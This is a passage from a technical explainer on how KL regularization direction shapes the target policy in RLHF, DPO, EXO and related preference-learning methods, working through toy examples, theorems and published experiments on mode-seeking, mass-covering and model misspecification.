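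Changing the regularizer also changes how the objective measures the policy's distance from the target. With the usual penalty, a policy falls short of the maximum by β KL(π‖π*). Writing π_f for the forward-regularized optimum and u(y) for π(y)/π_f(y), the same algebra gives a shortfall of

β Σ_y π_ref(y) (u(y) − 1 − log u(y)),

provided the reference model gives every response some probability. This average runs over the reference model, so it is neither KL direction between policy and target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the objective's gradient does not match a forward-KL gradient toward any fixed target, except in trivial cases. In the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), they emphasize that the regularizer determines both the target's shape and the divergence that training minimizes.

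MARA's correction is exact only for the usual regularizer. Under the forward-KL regularizer at β = 1, raising C's reward to 1.693 gives a target of (0.354, 0.188, 0.458), so C becomes more probable than A.

A method's documented penalty can differ from the regularizer it actually uses. GRPO adds a term whose average equals KL(π‖π_ref), but *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) lists the term's gradient as that of KL(π_ref‖π), because the usual implementation ignores how the policy affects which responses are sampled. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) reaches the same conclusion, although it calls KL(π_ref‖π) the "reverse" divergence. It also shows that GRPO changes the target further by dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group. For both reasons, the tilted target doesn't describe the policy GRPO leads to.

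### What "mode-seeking" means for two variants of DPO

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extend DPO to other regularizers. Their method, f-DPO, uses a family of divergences defined by a convex function f, and replaces the log ratio in DPO's implied reward with its derivative:

r(y) = β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant.

For the usual regularizer, f′(u) = log u + 1, which gives ordinary DPO. For the forward-KL regularizer, f′(u) = −1/u, and solving for the policy gives β π_ref/(λ − r) again. Each choice of f therefore gives a different target, even when the policy can represent any distribution.

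Wang and colleagues call the usual regularizer mode-seeking and illustrate this with the curve-fitting picture, which concerns a limited model. For the target, the label means that the probability of low-reward responses falls exponentially as their reward deficit grows relative to β.

For their main comparison, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The usual regularizer had the highest accuracy, 67.2%, and the lowest entropy, 12.25. The forward-KL regularizer had an accuracy of 54.3%, not far above guessing, and an entropy of 13.01. Its output also had a higher share of distinct word pairs, 0.210 compared with 0.151 for the usual regularizer. A weaker tilt would produce the same pattern. Because they report one result for each divergence, and not a range of β values, the comparison cannot separate the effect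 of the regularizer's direction from the effect of its strength.

The entropy-controlled version of DPO from Omura and colleagues keeps the usual regularizer but splits it into two parts. One part rewards entropy, and the other rewards responses that are likely under the reference model. Multiplying the entropy part by α gives the optimum

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/α) exp(r(y)/(αβ)).

This is the tilted target raised to the power 1/α. For an unrestricted policy, values of α below 1 only make the target sharper, though Omura and colleagues describe them as strengthening mode-seeking. The sharpening also increases the imbalance between equally rewarded responses, which changing β doesn't affect. At α = 0.8, A becomes 2.4 times as likely as C instead of twice as likely.

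Omura and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different values of α. When they sampled from the trained models without adjusting the temperature, entropy was 0.977 at α = 0.8, 1.323 for ordinary DPO and 1.718 at α = 1.2, as the formula predicts. A slightly sharper target also seemed to improve accuracy. At α = 0.9, the average score on grade-school math problems rose from 26.4 to 28.8, but scores varied by about two points between training runs.

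Slocum and colleagues make the same split but increase the weight on entropy, to flatten the target and recover diversity. At α = 2 in Omura and colleagues' notation, the ratio between A and C falls from 2 to 1.41, and at β = 0.1, B's probability rises from 0.003% to 0.4%. Halving β to 0.05 brings B back to about 0.003% but leaves the ratio at 1.41.

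## Step three: read the proof behind the label

The main argument for calling DPO mass-covering is that it minimizes a forward KL. This claim comes from a 2024 paper by Ji and colleagues, which introduced efficient exact optimization (EXO), a method designed to minimize reverse KL instead. Their proof is correct, but it applies to a generalized DPO loss that compares many responses at once and takes its labels from a reward model. Ordinary DPO compares two responses and learns from a recorded choice.

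### What the theorems prove

The generalized loss starts with K responses to one prompt, sampled from the reference model. A reward model scores them, and the scores become soft labels, which are probabilities that add up to one:

a_i = exp(r(y_i)/β_r) / Σ_j exp(r(y_j)/β_r).

The policy gives a second set of probabilities for the same K responses:

b_i = (π(y_i)/π_ref(y_i))^(β_π) / Σ_j (π(y_j)/π_ref(y_j))^(β_π).

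Here β_r scales the reward, β_π scales the policy's log ratios, and their product is β. The generalized DPO loss is the cross-entropy −Σ_i a_i log b_i, which equals KL(a‖b) plus a term that does not depend on the policy. EXO minimizes KL(b‖a).

Suppose a sample contains A, B and C from the running example once each, and β_r = β_π = 1. The labels are (0.422, 0.155, 0.422), while an untrained policy gives each response 1/3. Both losses reach their minimum when b equals a, which happens if the policy is π*.

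The proof then lets K grow without limit. Because the responses come from the reference model, the sample average of exp(r/β_r) approaches Z, and sums over the sample become averages under π_ref. Weighting π_ref by exp(r/β_r)/Z gives a tilted target, just as in forward-KL fitting. Theorem 3.3 concludes that the gradient of the generalized DPO loss becomes the gradient of

KL(π*_βr ‖ π̃), where π̃(y) ∝ π(y)^(β_π) π_ref(y)^(1 − β_π).

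The distribution π*_βr is the tilted target with β_r in place of β, and π̃ is a blend of the policy and the reference model. Theorem 3.2 gives the matching result for EXO, whose gradient becomes the gradient of KL(π̃ ‖ π*_βr). When β_π = 1, π̃ equals the policy, and EXO's gradient points in the same direction as RLHF's.

Both theorems hold for any policy the model can represent, not only at the optimum. So with enough responses per prompt, a model that can't match the target exactly would approximate it differently under each loss.

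### With two responses, the forward KL is between outcomes

Setting K = 2 and giving the recorded winner a label of 1 turns the generalized loss into ordinary DPO. DPO's expected loss, as derived earlier, is a constant plus a KL divergence between people's actual choices and the choices the policy predicts. This divergence is "forward" because the average runs over the actual choices, but it compares probabilities of winning, not probabilities of responses.

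Su and colleagues distinguish these levels by sorting training losses according to whether they match policies, rewards, reward differences or preference probabilities, and they place DPO in the last group. Other descriptions don't make this distinction. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, say the theorem shows that the DPO loss itself reduces to a forward KL between the policy and its target. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls forward KL "the wrong direction" for DPO without mentioning the condition on K.

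The condition matters because the pairwise loss and forward KL can rank two policies differently. Suppose a prompt has one good response with reward 5 and two poor ones with reward 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, and β = 1. The tilted target is then (0.943, 0.029, 0.029). The table compares a policy whose probabilities are wrong only for the two poor responses with one that gives the good response too little probability.

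| Policy | Forward KL from the target | Average pairwise divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (0.943, 0.057, 0.0006) | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.47 | 0.014 |

The pairwise column assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference model, as in the theorem. About 40% of pairs then contain both poor responses. People prefer neither, but the policy in the top row predicts that one of them will win 99% of the time. Forward KL gives this error little weight because the target rarely produces either response. The policy in the bottom row predicts that the good response will beat a poor one 90% of the time, when the true figure is 99.3%. The pairwise loss penalizes this error only slightly, even though the policy gives the good response barely half the probability it should.

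If a model could reach only these two policies, forward KL would select the top one and DPO the bottom one, even with unlimited data. So a result about forward KL between policies can't be applied to DPO when the model is limited, which is the case the label is supposed to describe.

### At DPO's settings, the theorem describes a blend

Even for large K, Theorem 3.3 describes the policy itself only if β_π = 1. Ji and colleagues note that DPO sets β_r = 1 and β_π = β. At β = 0.1, the blend combines the policy raised to the power 0.1 with the reference model raised to the power 0.9. The theorem compares this blend with the tilted target at β = 1, not at β = 0.1.

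In the running example, the target at β = 0.1 gives the bad response B a probability of 0.00003. Of the two policies in the table, one gives B far too much probability and the other far too little, but both keep A twice as likely as C. The table shows their distances from the target in both directions, first for the policy itself and then for the blend in the theorem.

| Policy's probability for B | Forward KL, policy | Reverse KL, policy | Forward KL, blend | Reverse KL, blend |
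|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.00014 | 0.00003 | 0.023 | 0.020 |

The two KL directions differ by a factor of about five in each row for the policy itself, but by less than 15% for the blend. Blending shrinks the log ratios to a tenth of their size, which brings both policies close to the flatter target, and the two directions nearly agree when distributions are close. Larger reward differences would make the two directions differ more again, but with the modest rewards in this example, the direction in the theorem makes little practical difference at DPO's settings.

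### EXO on preference pairs has a different target

When EXO and DPO both learn from recorded choices, they generally have different population optima, so comparing them is not a clean test of KL direction.

The difference comes from how EXO handles labels. A reverse KL against a label of exactly zero would be infinite, so Ji and colleagues give the winner a label of 1 − ε and the loser ε. Suppose people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, and the policy implies a probability of q. In a fraction p of the comparisons, the label for y₁ is 1 − ε, and in the rest it is ε. Writing KL(q‖s) for the divergence between coins with those probabilities of heads, EXO's expected loss is

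p KL(q‖1 − ε) + (1 − p) KL(q‖ε).

The derivative of KL(q‖s) with respect to q is the log-odds of q minus the log-odds of s. Setting the derivative of the whole loss to zero gives

log(q/(1 − q)) = (2p − 1) log((1 − ε)/ε).

DPO's optimum is log(p/(1 − p)). In effect, DPO averages the labels and then takes the log-odds, while EXO takes the log-odds of each label and then averages them. When ε is close to zero, the labels have extreme log-odds, and EXO carries these into the policy.

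| True preference p | DPO | EXO, ε = 0.001 | EXO, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 0.731 | 1.00 | 3.19 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 5.53 | 1.76 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 6.89 | 2.19 |
| 1 | no finite optimum | 6.91 | 2.20 |

Ji and colleagues used ε = 0.001 in all their experiments. At that value, EXO's target policy is much sharper than DPO's unless people nearly always agree. In the running example with β_π = 1, EXO's target is (0.649, 0.027, 0.324), the same as DPO's at β = 0.31. An EXO policy may therefore put less probability on B than a DPO policy just because it has reached its own target. At ε = 0.1, the two methods' log-odds stay within 10% of each other for preferences between 50% and 80%.

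EXO's best values for separate pairs can also conflict. Suppose A's reward is one unit above B's, and B's is one unit above C's. At ε = 0.001, the best log-odds are 3.19 for A over B, 3.19 for B over C, and 5.26 for A over C. A policy's log-odds have to add up, so a policy that matched the first two would have log-odds of 6.38 for A over C. No policy can match all three values, although these preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and DPO can match them. EXO's optimum therefore depends on how often the data compare each pair.

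The bottom row of the table shows an advantage of smoothing. With one label per pair, EXO's loss has a minimum at 6.91, while DPO's has none.

Kim and colleagues similarly show that a pairwise loss built from the Jeffrey divergence, the sum of the two KL directions, generally has a different optimum from DPO's. *ADPO* (2025) argues that reverse KL is brittle when labels are noisy, so it uses forward KL over groups of sampled responses. The calculation for ε = 0.001 supports this for pairs, since EXO more than triples the log-odds of a 55–45 split.

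*The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives a different formula for EXO on pairs, the DPO loss with π and π_ref swapped. The swap reverses the sign of the implied reward difference, so training with the formula as printed would make rejected responses more likely.

These problems don't arise when EXO uses soft labels from a reward model. It then needs no smoothing, and for any K ≥ 2, EXO and generalized DPO both have the tilted target as their population optimum.

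### The 2024 experiments

In their most controlled experiment, Ji and colleagues had GPT-2 large continue film reviews from the IMDB dataset in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 512 test openings and plotted average reward against KL(π‖π_ref) for a series of checkpoints.

When trained on preferences, EXO earned much more reward than ordinary DPO at the same KL. With a learned reward model, EXO improved as K increased, though results were similar at K = 4 and K = 8. Generalized DPO beat ordinary DPO at K = 4 but did worse at K = 8. Ji and colleagues attribute the decline to mean-seeking. Their explanation fits the theorem, since a larger K brings the loss closer to forward KL between policies.

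Differences in sharpness confound this plot less than they confound a comparison of single policies. For a given reward function, the tilted targets at different values of β trace the curve of highest possible reward at each KL. Lowering β moves the target along that curve, so a sharper target alone would not explain why one method gets more reward at the same KL.

But the plot's axes also favor EXO. They are the two terms of the RLHF objective, and a policy's shortfall in that objective is proportional to its reverse KL from the target. If a model can't represent the target, a method that minimizes reverse KL should do best on this measure. The result supports EXO as a way to optimize the RLHF objective, but it doesn't show whether DPO's policy covers more of the target.

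To examine coverage more directly, Ji and colleagues ran a second analysis. They sampled 256 continuations of a given opening from the reference model, estimated how much each trained policy raised or lowered their probability, and compared the results with the tilted target. EXO matched the target closely on continuations that were likely under the reference model, while DPO gave too much probability to unlikely ones. Plots for several other openings looked similar.

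Ji and colleagues read this as mean-seeking, but both policies came from preference training, where the targets differ. If the classifier always labeled the higher-scoring continuation as the winner, then DPO had no finite optimum, and EXO's optimum had the same log-odds of 6.91 on every pair, however large the difference in reward. Neither method would then have the tilted target in the plot as its optimum. The plot also uses only samples from the reference model, so it doesn't show how much probability either policy placed on continuations outside that sample.

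The larger experiments trained Pythia 2.8B to summarize Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to give helpful answers in dialogue. The table shows each trained model's win rate against the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model it started from, as judged by a reward model and by GPT-4. PPO is the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF.

| Method | TL;DR, reward model | TL;DR, GPT-4 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, GPT-4 |
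|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, from preferences | 68.3% | 57.0% | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| EXO, from preferences | 92.5% | 83.0% | 76.4% | 73.0% |
| Generalized DPO, with a reward model | 82.7% | 70.0% | 79.9% | 75.5% |
| EXO, with a reward model | 97.3% | 88.5% | 85.6% | 83.5% |
| PPO | 93.2% | 77.0% | 75.0% | 66.5% |

The top two rows can't isolate the effect of KL direction, because the two methods had very different targets even though both used β_π = 0.5. When 73.1% of people prefer a response, DPO's target multiplies that response's odds under the reference model by 7.4. EXO's target multiplies them by about 590, as DPO's would at β = 0.16. Ji and colleagues varied β_r and β_π only for EXO with a reward model, so their tuning experiments do not show how well DPO would have done with a smaller β.

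The rows with a reward model provide better evidence. Both losses had the same target, with K = 4 and β = 0.05, but EXO was 14.6 points ahead on TL;DR when scored by the reward model. Something other than the target must have caused this gap. KL direction is a plausible cause, although with only four responses per prompt, neither loss equals a KL divergence between policies.

KL direction alone does not predict the ranking in the dialogue results. PPO optimizes the RLHF objective, which corresponds to reverse KL, yet both judges rated it below generalized DPO. Difficulties in training PPO might explain this, but if so, differences in training could also contribute to EXO's lead.

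In another experiment on the dialogue task, Ji and colleagues kept the target and the KL direction fixed and trained models using EXO with four combinations of β_r and β_π whose product was always 0.05. GPT-4 judged the models' responses against the SFT model's, and their win rates ranged from 76.5% to 83.5%. That seven-point range is nearly as large as the eight-point difference between EXO and generalized DPO. GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts for each model, so chance could explain some of both differences.

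### Later comparisons of EXO and DPO

Kim and colleagues trained models with both methods again, starting from the same SFT version of Pythia 2.8B. They used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, and had GPT-4 judge the output for 100 test prompts.

| Method | Win rate against SFT model | Win rate against preferred responses | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.5% | 48.5% | 2.80 |
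| EXO | 70.5% | 49.5% | 2.32 |

EXO's 15-point lead in Ji and colleagues' dialogue experiment disappeared in the later experiment. DPO's smaller β may be part of the reason, since its win rate against the SFT model rose from 58% to 71.5%. The experiments also differed in training data, optimizer and sampling temperature, so we can't attribute the change to β alone.

The mode-seeking label predicts the drop in entropy, which Kim and colleagues attribute to weaker mode coverage. EXO's sharper target also predicts the drop. For a 73.1% preference, EXO at these settings has the same target as DPO at β = 0.03. Training EXO with ε = 0.1, or DPO at several smaller values of β, would help separate the two explanations.

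Kim and colleagues also tested new losses that share DPO's target but weight the comparisons differently during training. Their best one raised the win rate against the SFT model to 77.0% and entropy to 3.01. Quality and diversity can therefore both change while the population optimum stays the same.

In *f-PO*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024) put DPO and EXO at opposite ends of a family of losses controlled by a parameter α. They swap the names of the two KL directions, calling DPO "reverse KL" and EXO "forward KL". Their table compares the new losses with DPO and EXO on TL;DR and dialogue, but the DPO and EXO results come from Ji and colleagues, so the table does not replicate those results.

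In Han and colleagues' experiments with Pythia 2.8B on dialogue, the best value of α was 0.1, close to EXO. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, they replaced DPO's log ratios with length-averaged log-likelihoods and chose values of α between 0.925 and 0.99, close to DPO. With smoothed labels, changing α alters the target as well as the divergence, so these results don't show which KL direction is better for either group of models.

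## Step four: ask whether the model can represent the target

With unlimited data and complete optimization, KL direction can affect the trained policy only if the model cannot represent the tilted target, π*. The target is realizable if some setting of the parameters gives π* exactly. If no setting does, the model is misspecified, and training on each objective gives the representable policy with the smallest error under that objective.

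| Objective | Error it minimizes | What the average runs over |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with an exact reward model | Reverse KL, KL(π‖π*) | The policy's responses |
| Forward-KL fitting | Forward KL, KL(π*‖π) | The target's responses |
| DPO | KL between true and predicted preference probabilities | The pairs in the dataset |

The RLHF and forward-KL objectives both measure how far the policy is from the target, so "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" have a clear meaning for them. The DPO objective measures something else and needs a separate analysis.

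### Why a language model might miss its target

A language model writes one token at a time, so it matches π* only if every next-token probability is right. After a partial response h, the target's probability for the next token v is

π*(v|h) ∝ π_ref(v|h) · E[exp(r/β)],

where the average runs over the ways the reference model would finish the response after v. A reward model only has to score a finished response. The policy has to reflect, at each token, how well all the possible endings would score. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, argue from this formula that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size.

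Some of these averages are extremely hard to compute. Suppose a response poses a puzzle and then solves it, and a short program rewards correct solutions. Checking a solution is quick, but the right probability for the puzzle's wording depends on how many solutions the puzzle has. *Limitations of autoregressive models and their alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) examines this kind of difficulty. Dymetman cites it for the result that, with some reference models and simple pass–fail checks, no autoregressive model can match the target. Researchers suspect the same is true even when the check is only whether a certain word appears.

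There are also reasons to doubt that the gap is large in practice. An impossibility result for some targets does not measure the error on ordinary prompts. The policy starts preference training as a copy of the reference model, and the target approaches the reference model as β grows, so the policy should be able to represent the target almost exactly when β is large. Representing the target is harder in distillation, because a small model has to imitate a large one. Researchers who study misspecification usually create it deliberately, by restricting a toy model or freezing layers, so their experiments show the effects of a gap but not its usual size.

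A gap between policy and target can matter even when it is small on average. Zucchet and Linderman prove that the two KL directions have similar gradients near the target, but their proof requires the ratio of policy to target to be near 1 for every token. A small average KL does not guarantee this, because the average gives little weight to rare tokens.

### A rule that a bigram model cannot express

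Dymetman built an example small enough to compute exactly. Each response has three tokens, and each token is 0, 1 or 2, which makes 27 possible sequences. A sequence is valid and gets a reward of 1 if its first and last tokens match. The nine valid sequences make up about 35% of the reference model's output. The policy is a bigram model, which generates each token using only the one before it. It cannot express the rule because it has no access to the first token when it generates the last.

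As β approaches zero, the tilted target approaches the reference model restricted to valid sequences, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Its entropy is about 2.0. The bigram policy trained on the RLHF objective ends up far from it:

| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
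| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

Entropy starts at about 3.1 when β is very large, and validity rises to nearly 1 as β shrinks. By contrast, the bigram model with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model covers all nine valid sequences, but only 39% of its output is valid, barely more than the reference model's. The reason is easier to see with a uniform reference model, which makes every pair of neighboring tokens equally common among the nine valid sequences. A bigram model can learn only those pair frequencies, so the forward-KL fit is uniform over all 27 sequences and only a third of its output is valid.

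The collapsed policy is also a poor approximation by total variation distance, which favors neither direction. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of responses. The collapsed policy is 0.67 from the filtered model, while the best bigram policy that Dymetman found is 0.37 from it. Across eight random reference models, the averages were 0.70 (at β = 0.02) and 0.36.

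The RLHF objective accepts this distortion because of how it trades reward against KL. For two policies π and π′,

J(π′) − J(π) = (difference in average reward) − β × (difference in KL from the reference model).

When β is small, a slight gain in validity can outweigh a large distortion. In another of Dymetman's examples, three of five responses are valid. One policy is 93% valid and has a total variation distance of 0.07 from the filtered model. Another is 98% valid but puts 88% of its probability on a single response, and its distance is 0.54. Their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.44 and 1.22. The second policy therefore has the higher objective whenever β is below 0.064, which is within the range developers commonly use.

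Misspecification explains only part of the bigram policy's collapse, which Dymetman attributes to it. A bigram policy that always produces valid output can use at most three sequences, one for each middle token. If it used two with the same middle token, it would sometimes join the start of one to the end of the other, and the result would be invalid. The sequences 000, 111 and 222 have different middle tokens, so the policy can use all three. A policy that keeps them in the reference model's proportions is just as valid as one that keeps only 000, and it is closer to the reference model, so it has a higher RLHF objective at every β. Its total variation distance from the filtered model is about 0.49.

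So limited capacity explains the drop from nine sequences to three, but the drop from three to one happened because training failed to find the best fit. The three-sequence policy is better by only about 0.43β, or 0.004 at β = 0.01, and gradient ascent did not find it. Dymetman also saw collapse in a larger model that can represent the target, which suggests that the training path is the cause there too.

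In this example, the labels do predict the best fits at small β. The reverse KL fit keeps a few valid sequences, and the forward KL fit covers all of them but also includes many invalid ones. At β = 0.5, however, the policy trained on the RLHF objective is still broad, so whether the "mode-seeking" label applies also depends on β.

### How the remaining error changes entropy

For forward KL, misspecification affects entropy according to an exact rule. Zucchet and Linderman derive it for distillation, where a student model imitates a teacher whose distribution is the target. The student computes a score, or logit, for each token, and a softmax turns these into probabilities, so a token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared by all tokens in that context.

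Suppose training has reached a minimum of the forward KL. Scaling all the student's logits up or down slightly then leaves the loss unchanged to first order. The derivative of the loss with respect to this scale is the average logit under the student's distribution minus the average logit under the teacher's. Averaged over contexts, the two must be equal. The constants cancel, so the student's log-probabilities also have the same average under both distributions. Reversing the sign gives

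H(student) = −E_teacher[log student] = H(teacher) + KL(teacher‖student),

where H is entropy and every term is an average over the training contexts. The student's entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the forward KL that remains.

The bigram example follows the same rule. The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0 and the remaining forward KL is 1.02, so the forward-KL fit has an entropy of about 3.0. The maximum entropy for 27 sequences is 3.3.

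Reverse KL has no such rule. It equals −E_student[log teacher] − H(student), so minimizing it favors tokens with high teacher probability but also favors higher student entropy. Which effect is stronger depends on the task. For example, suppose a model must use the same next-token distribution in two contexts. The forward-KL fit is the average of the two targets, while the reverse-KL fit is their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one.

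| Targets in the two contexts | Target entropy | Forward-KL fit and its entropy | Reverse-KL fit and its entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.499, 0.001) and (0.5, 0.001, 0.499) | 0.70 | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), 1.04 | (0.918, 0.041, 0.041), 0.34 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) | 0.39 | (0.475, 0.475, 0.05), 0.86 | (0.447, 0.447, 0.105), 0.96 |

When the targets share a likely token, the reverse-KL fit concentrates on it and entropy falls, as the mode-seeking label predicts. When they favor different tokens, the fit has no shared token to concentrate on, and its entropy is higher than that of both the targets and the forward-KL fit.

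Zucchet and Linderman found the same reversal in their single-layer toy model when they varied the number of contexts from 192 to 67,584. Forward KL always raised entropy above the teacher's. Reverse KL lowered it until there were too many contexts to fit or the teacher's distributions became too diffuse, then raised it.

They also derive the size of the increase for a very diffuse teacher. Both KL directions then reduce to the same least-squares problem, and the entropy gap is approximately

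(1 − h/n) × (log d − H(teacher)),

where h is the size of the layer's input, n is the number of contexts and d is the size of the vocabulary. With h = 128 and n = 2,048, the student loses about 94% of the difference between the teacher's entropy and the maximum, and its predictions are almost uniform.

### Entropy in language models

Under the forward-KL rule, a fully trained language model's average entropy should equal its average cross-entropy loss on its training data. Zucchet and Linderman confirmed this for two open model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. The result supports the derivation at realistic scale, but we can't tell from it how badly the models are misspecified, because the loss also includes the unknown entropy of the text itself.

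To compare the two directions directly, they trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate teachers with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on math problems. With every teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the text came from the teacher or the student. Switching the source of the text had only a third to a half as much effect as switching the KL direction. Reverse KL never raised average entropy in any of their language-model experiments, so the reversal remains a toy-model result.

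These runs cannot show that limited capacity caused the difference. They lasted only 800 steps, and training on two objectives with the same optimum can give different results that early. Teacher size had almost no effect. This might count against capacity as the cause, but the three teachers had nearly equal entropy and all came from the same larger models.

Reverse KL had a stronger effect in self-distillation, where the teacher is the student model with extra information about the task. When Zucchet and Linderman trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model this way on chemistry questions, the student's entropy collapsed. The teacher already had lower entropy because of the extra information, and each drop in the student's entropy carried over to the next teacher. Because of this feedback, the collapse is weak evidence about what reverse KL does with a fixed target such as π*.

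*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* reports that students trained with reverse KL were overconfident after longer training. Their average prediction confidence was 0.91, higher than their teacher's, while students trained with forward KL averaged 0.75. The reverse KL students' output also had a smaller share of distinct word pairs (0.600 versus 0.755), although another measure of diversity barely differed.

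The paper traces the overconfidence to a term in the gradient. Let q be the student's probability for the correct token, and let D be the reverse KL between the student's and the teacher's distributions over all the other tokens. Reverse KL contains the term (1 − q)D, which a student can reduce by matching the other tokens better or by raising q. If limited capacity keeps D above zero, raising q still reduces this term even after q equals the teacher's probability. But the student doesn't always end up overconfident. In the table's second pair of targets, the reverse-KL fit gives only 0.447 to the token with a target probability of 0.9, because raising it further would increase the error in the other context.

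### DPO's fit depends on which pairs people compare

When preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's policy depends on the mix of pairs in the training data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that limited policy capacity has the same effect, even if the preferences fit Bradley–Terry exactly. DPO then projects the true reward onto the rewards that the policy can express. The paper calls this a "reverse-KL" projection, although its formula averages over the true preference probabilities.

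Their example has three responses, a₁, a₂ and a₃, with rewards equivalent to 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the policy has a single parameter θ:

π_θ = (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1)/(e^θ + e^(−θ) + 1).

Raising the probability of a₂ above that of a₃ therefore always lowers the probability of a₁ below that of a₃, even though a₁ is better than a₃. At β = 1, the tilted target is (0.245, 0.665, 0.090), which no value of θ can produce.

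The policy's implied reward differences are 2θ between a₁ and a₂, θ between a₁ and a₃, and −θ between a₂ and a₃. The true differences are −1, 1 and 2. Each pair on its own would thus set θ to a different value: −0.5, 1 or −2. DPO's solution is a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears. Solving for every fit at β = 1 gives:

| Fit | θ | Policy for a₁, a₂, a₃ | Average reward | Entropy |
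|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (RLHF with the true reward) | −1.00 | (0.090, 0.665, 0.245) | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| Forward KL | −0.68 | (0.146, 0.566, 0.288) | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.43 | (0.205, 0.481, 0.314) | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| DPO, only a₂ and a₃ | −2.00 | (0.016, 0.867, 0.117) | 1.75 | 0.44 |
| DPO, only a₁ and a₃ | 1.00 | (0.665, 0.090, 0.245) | 0.85 | 0.83 |

With equal counts, the DPO fit is broader than either KL fit, and someone might call it mass-covering. If the dataset compares only the best response with the worst, the DPO fit is narrower than either and looks mode-seeking. If it compares only a₁ with a₃, DPO makes the best response the least likely, and the average reward falls below the reference model's 1.0. The loss, the model and the rewards are the same in all three cases.

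The reversal can happen even when the dataset includes every pair. θ becomes positive once the pair a₁ and a₃ appears more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the others, or in about 65% of comparisons. Drawing both responses from the reference model would give equal counts here and avoid the reversal. If pairs are selected in other ways, the reversal can still occur, even if the reference model gives every response a reasonable probability.

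Retraining with different weights on the preference pairs can test for misspecification. If the model can represent the target and the pairs connect all the responses, the new weights don't change DPO's optimum. If the policy changes substantially anyway, even with plenty of data and complete training, that is a sign that it cannot fit all the preferences. The same change would occur if the preferences didn't follow the Bradley–Terry model, so that has to be checked separately.

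Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implied reward of each response in the dataset. The offsets can absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. A penalty limits them to changes that, to a first approximation, would not alter the RLHF solution. In the example, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5 for any mix of pairs that connects the three responses, so the result no longer depends on pair counts. It still differs from RLHF's −1.00 because the approximation is accurate only for large β.

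Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and measured its accuracy on the MMLU-Pro exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's larger gain does not establish that DPO's policy was misspecified, because AuxDPO adds two free variables for every comparison, and these could also absorb errors in the labels.

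### When the reward model is limited too

RLHF avoids the reversal in the example because its reward model can represent the true reward. If the reward model could represent only rewards of the form (θ, −θ, 0), it would fit the same θ as DPO, and RLHF would return the same policy as DPO. Shi and colleagues prove this equivalence in general for reward models and policies that can represent the same rewards.

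Shi and colleagues also find that RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward model is exact and the policy is limited. When the reward model is limited and the policy can represent the target, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If both are limited in different ways, either method can do better. The paper scores the methods by the RLHF objective under the true reward, so RLHF's advantage with an exact reward model partly reflects the choice of measure. Comparing the methods by forward KL could give a different result.

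Drawing DPO's pairs from the current policy does not always help. Shi and colleagues prove that when the policy is limited in what it can represent, RLHF can strictly outperform online DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to make the two objectives agree. But if the reward model and the policy have the same limits, online DPO can outperform both RLHF and ordinary DPO.

They tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was limited and the reward was exact, while online DPO did better when the reward model was limited and the policy was not.

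The results match the theory, but freezing layers changes how training proceeds as well as what the model can represent. RLHF also outperformed DPO when neither model was limited, after Shi and colleagues increased the scale of the rewards. A gap between RLHF and DPO therefore does not by itself show that the policy cannot represent its target.

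## Step five: ask what the available comparisons determine

A policy that can represent the tilted target may still fail to reach it, because training minimizes the average loss over a finite set of recorded choices rather than the expected loss. With too few choices, this average can have many minimizers or none.

### One comparison and three responses

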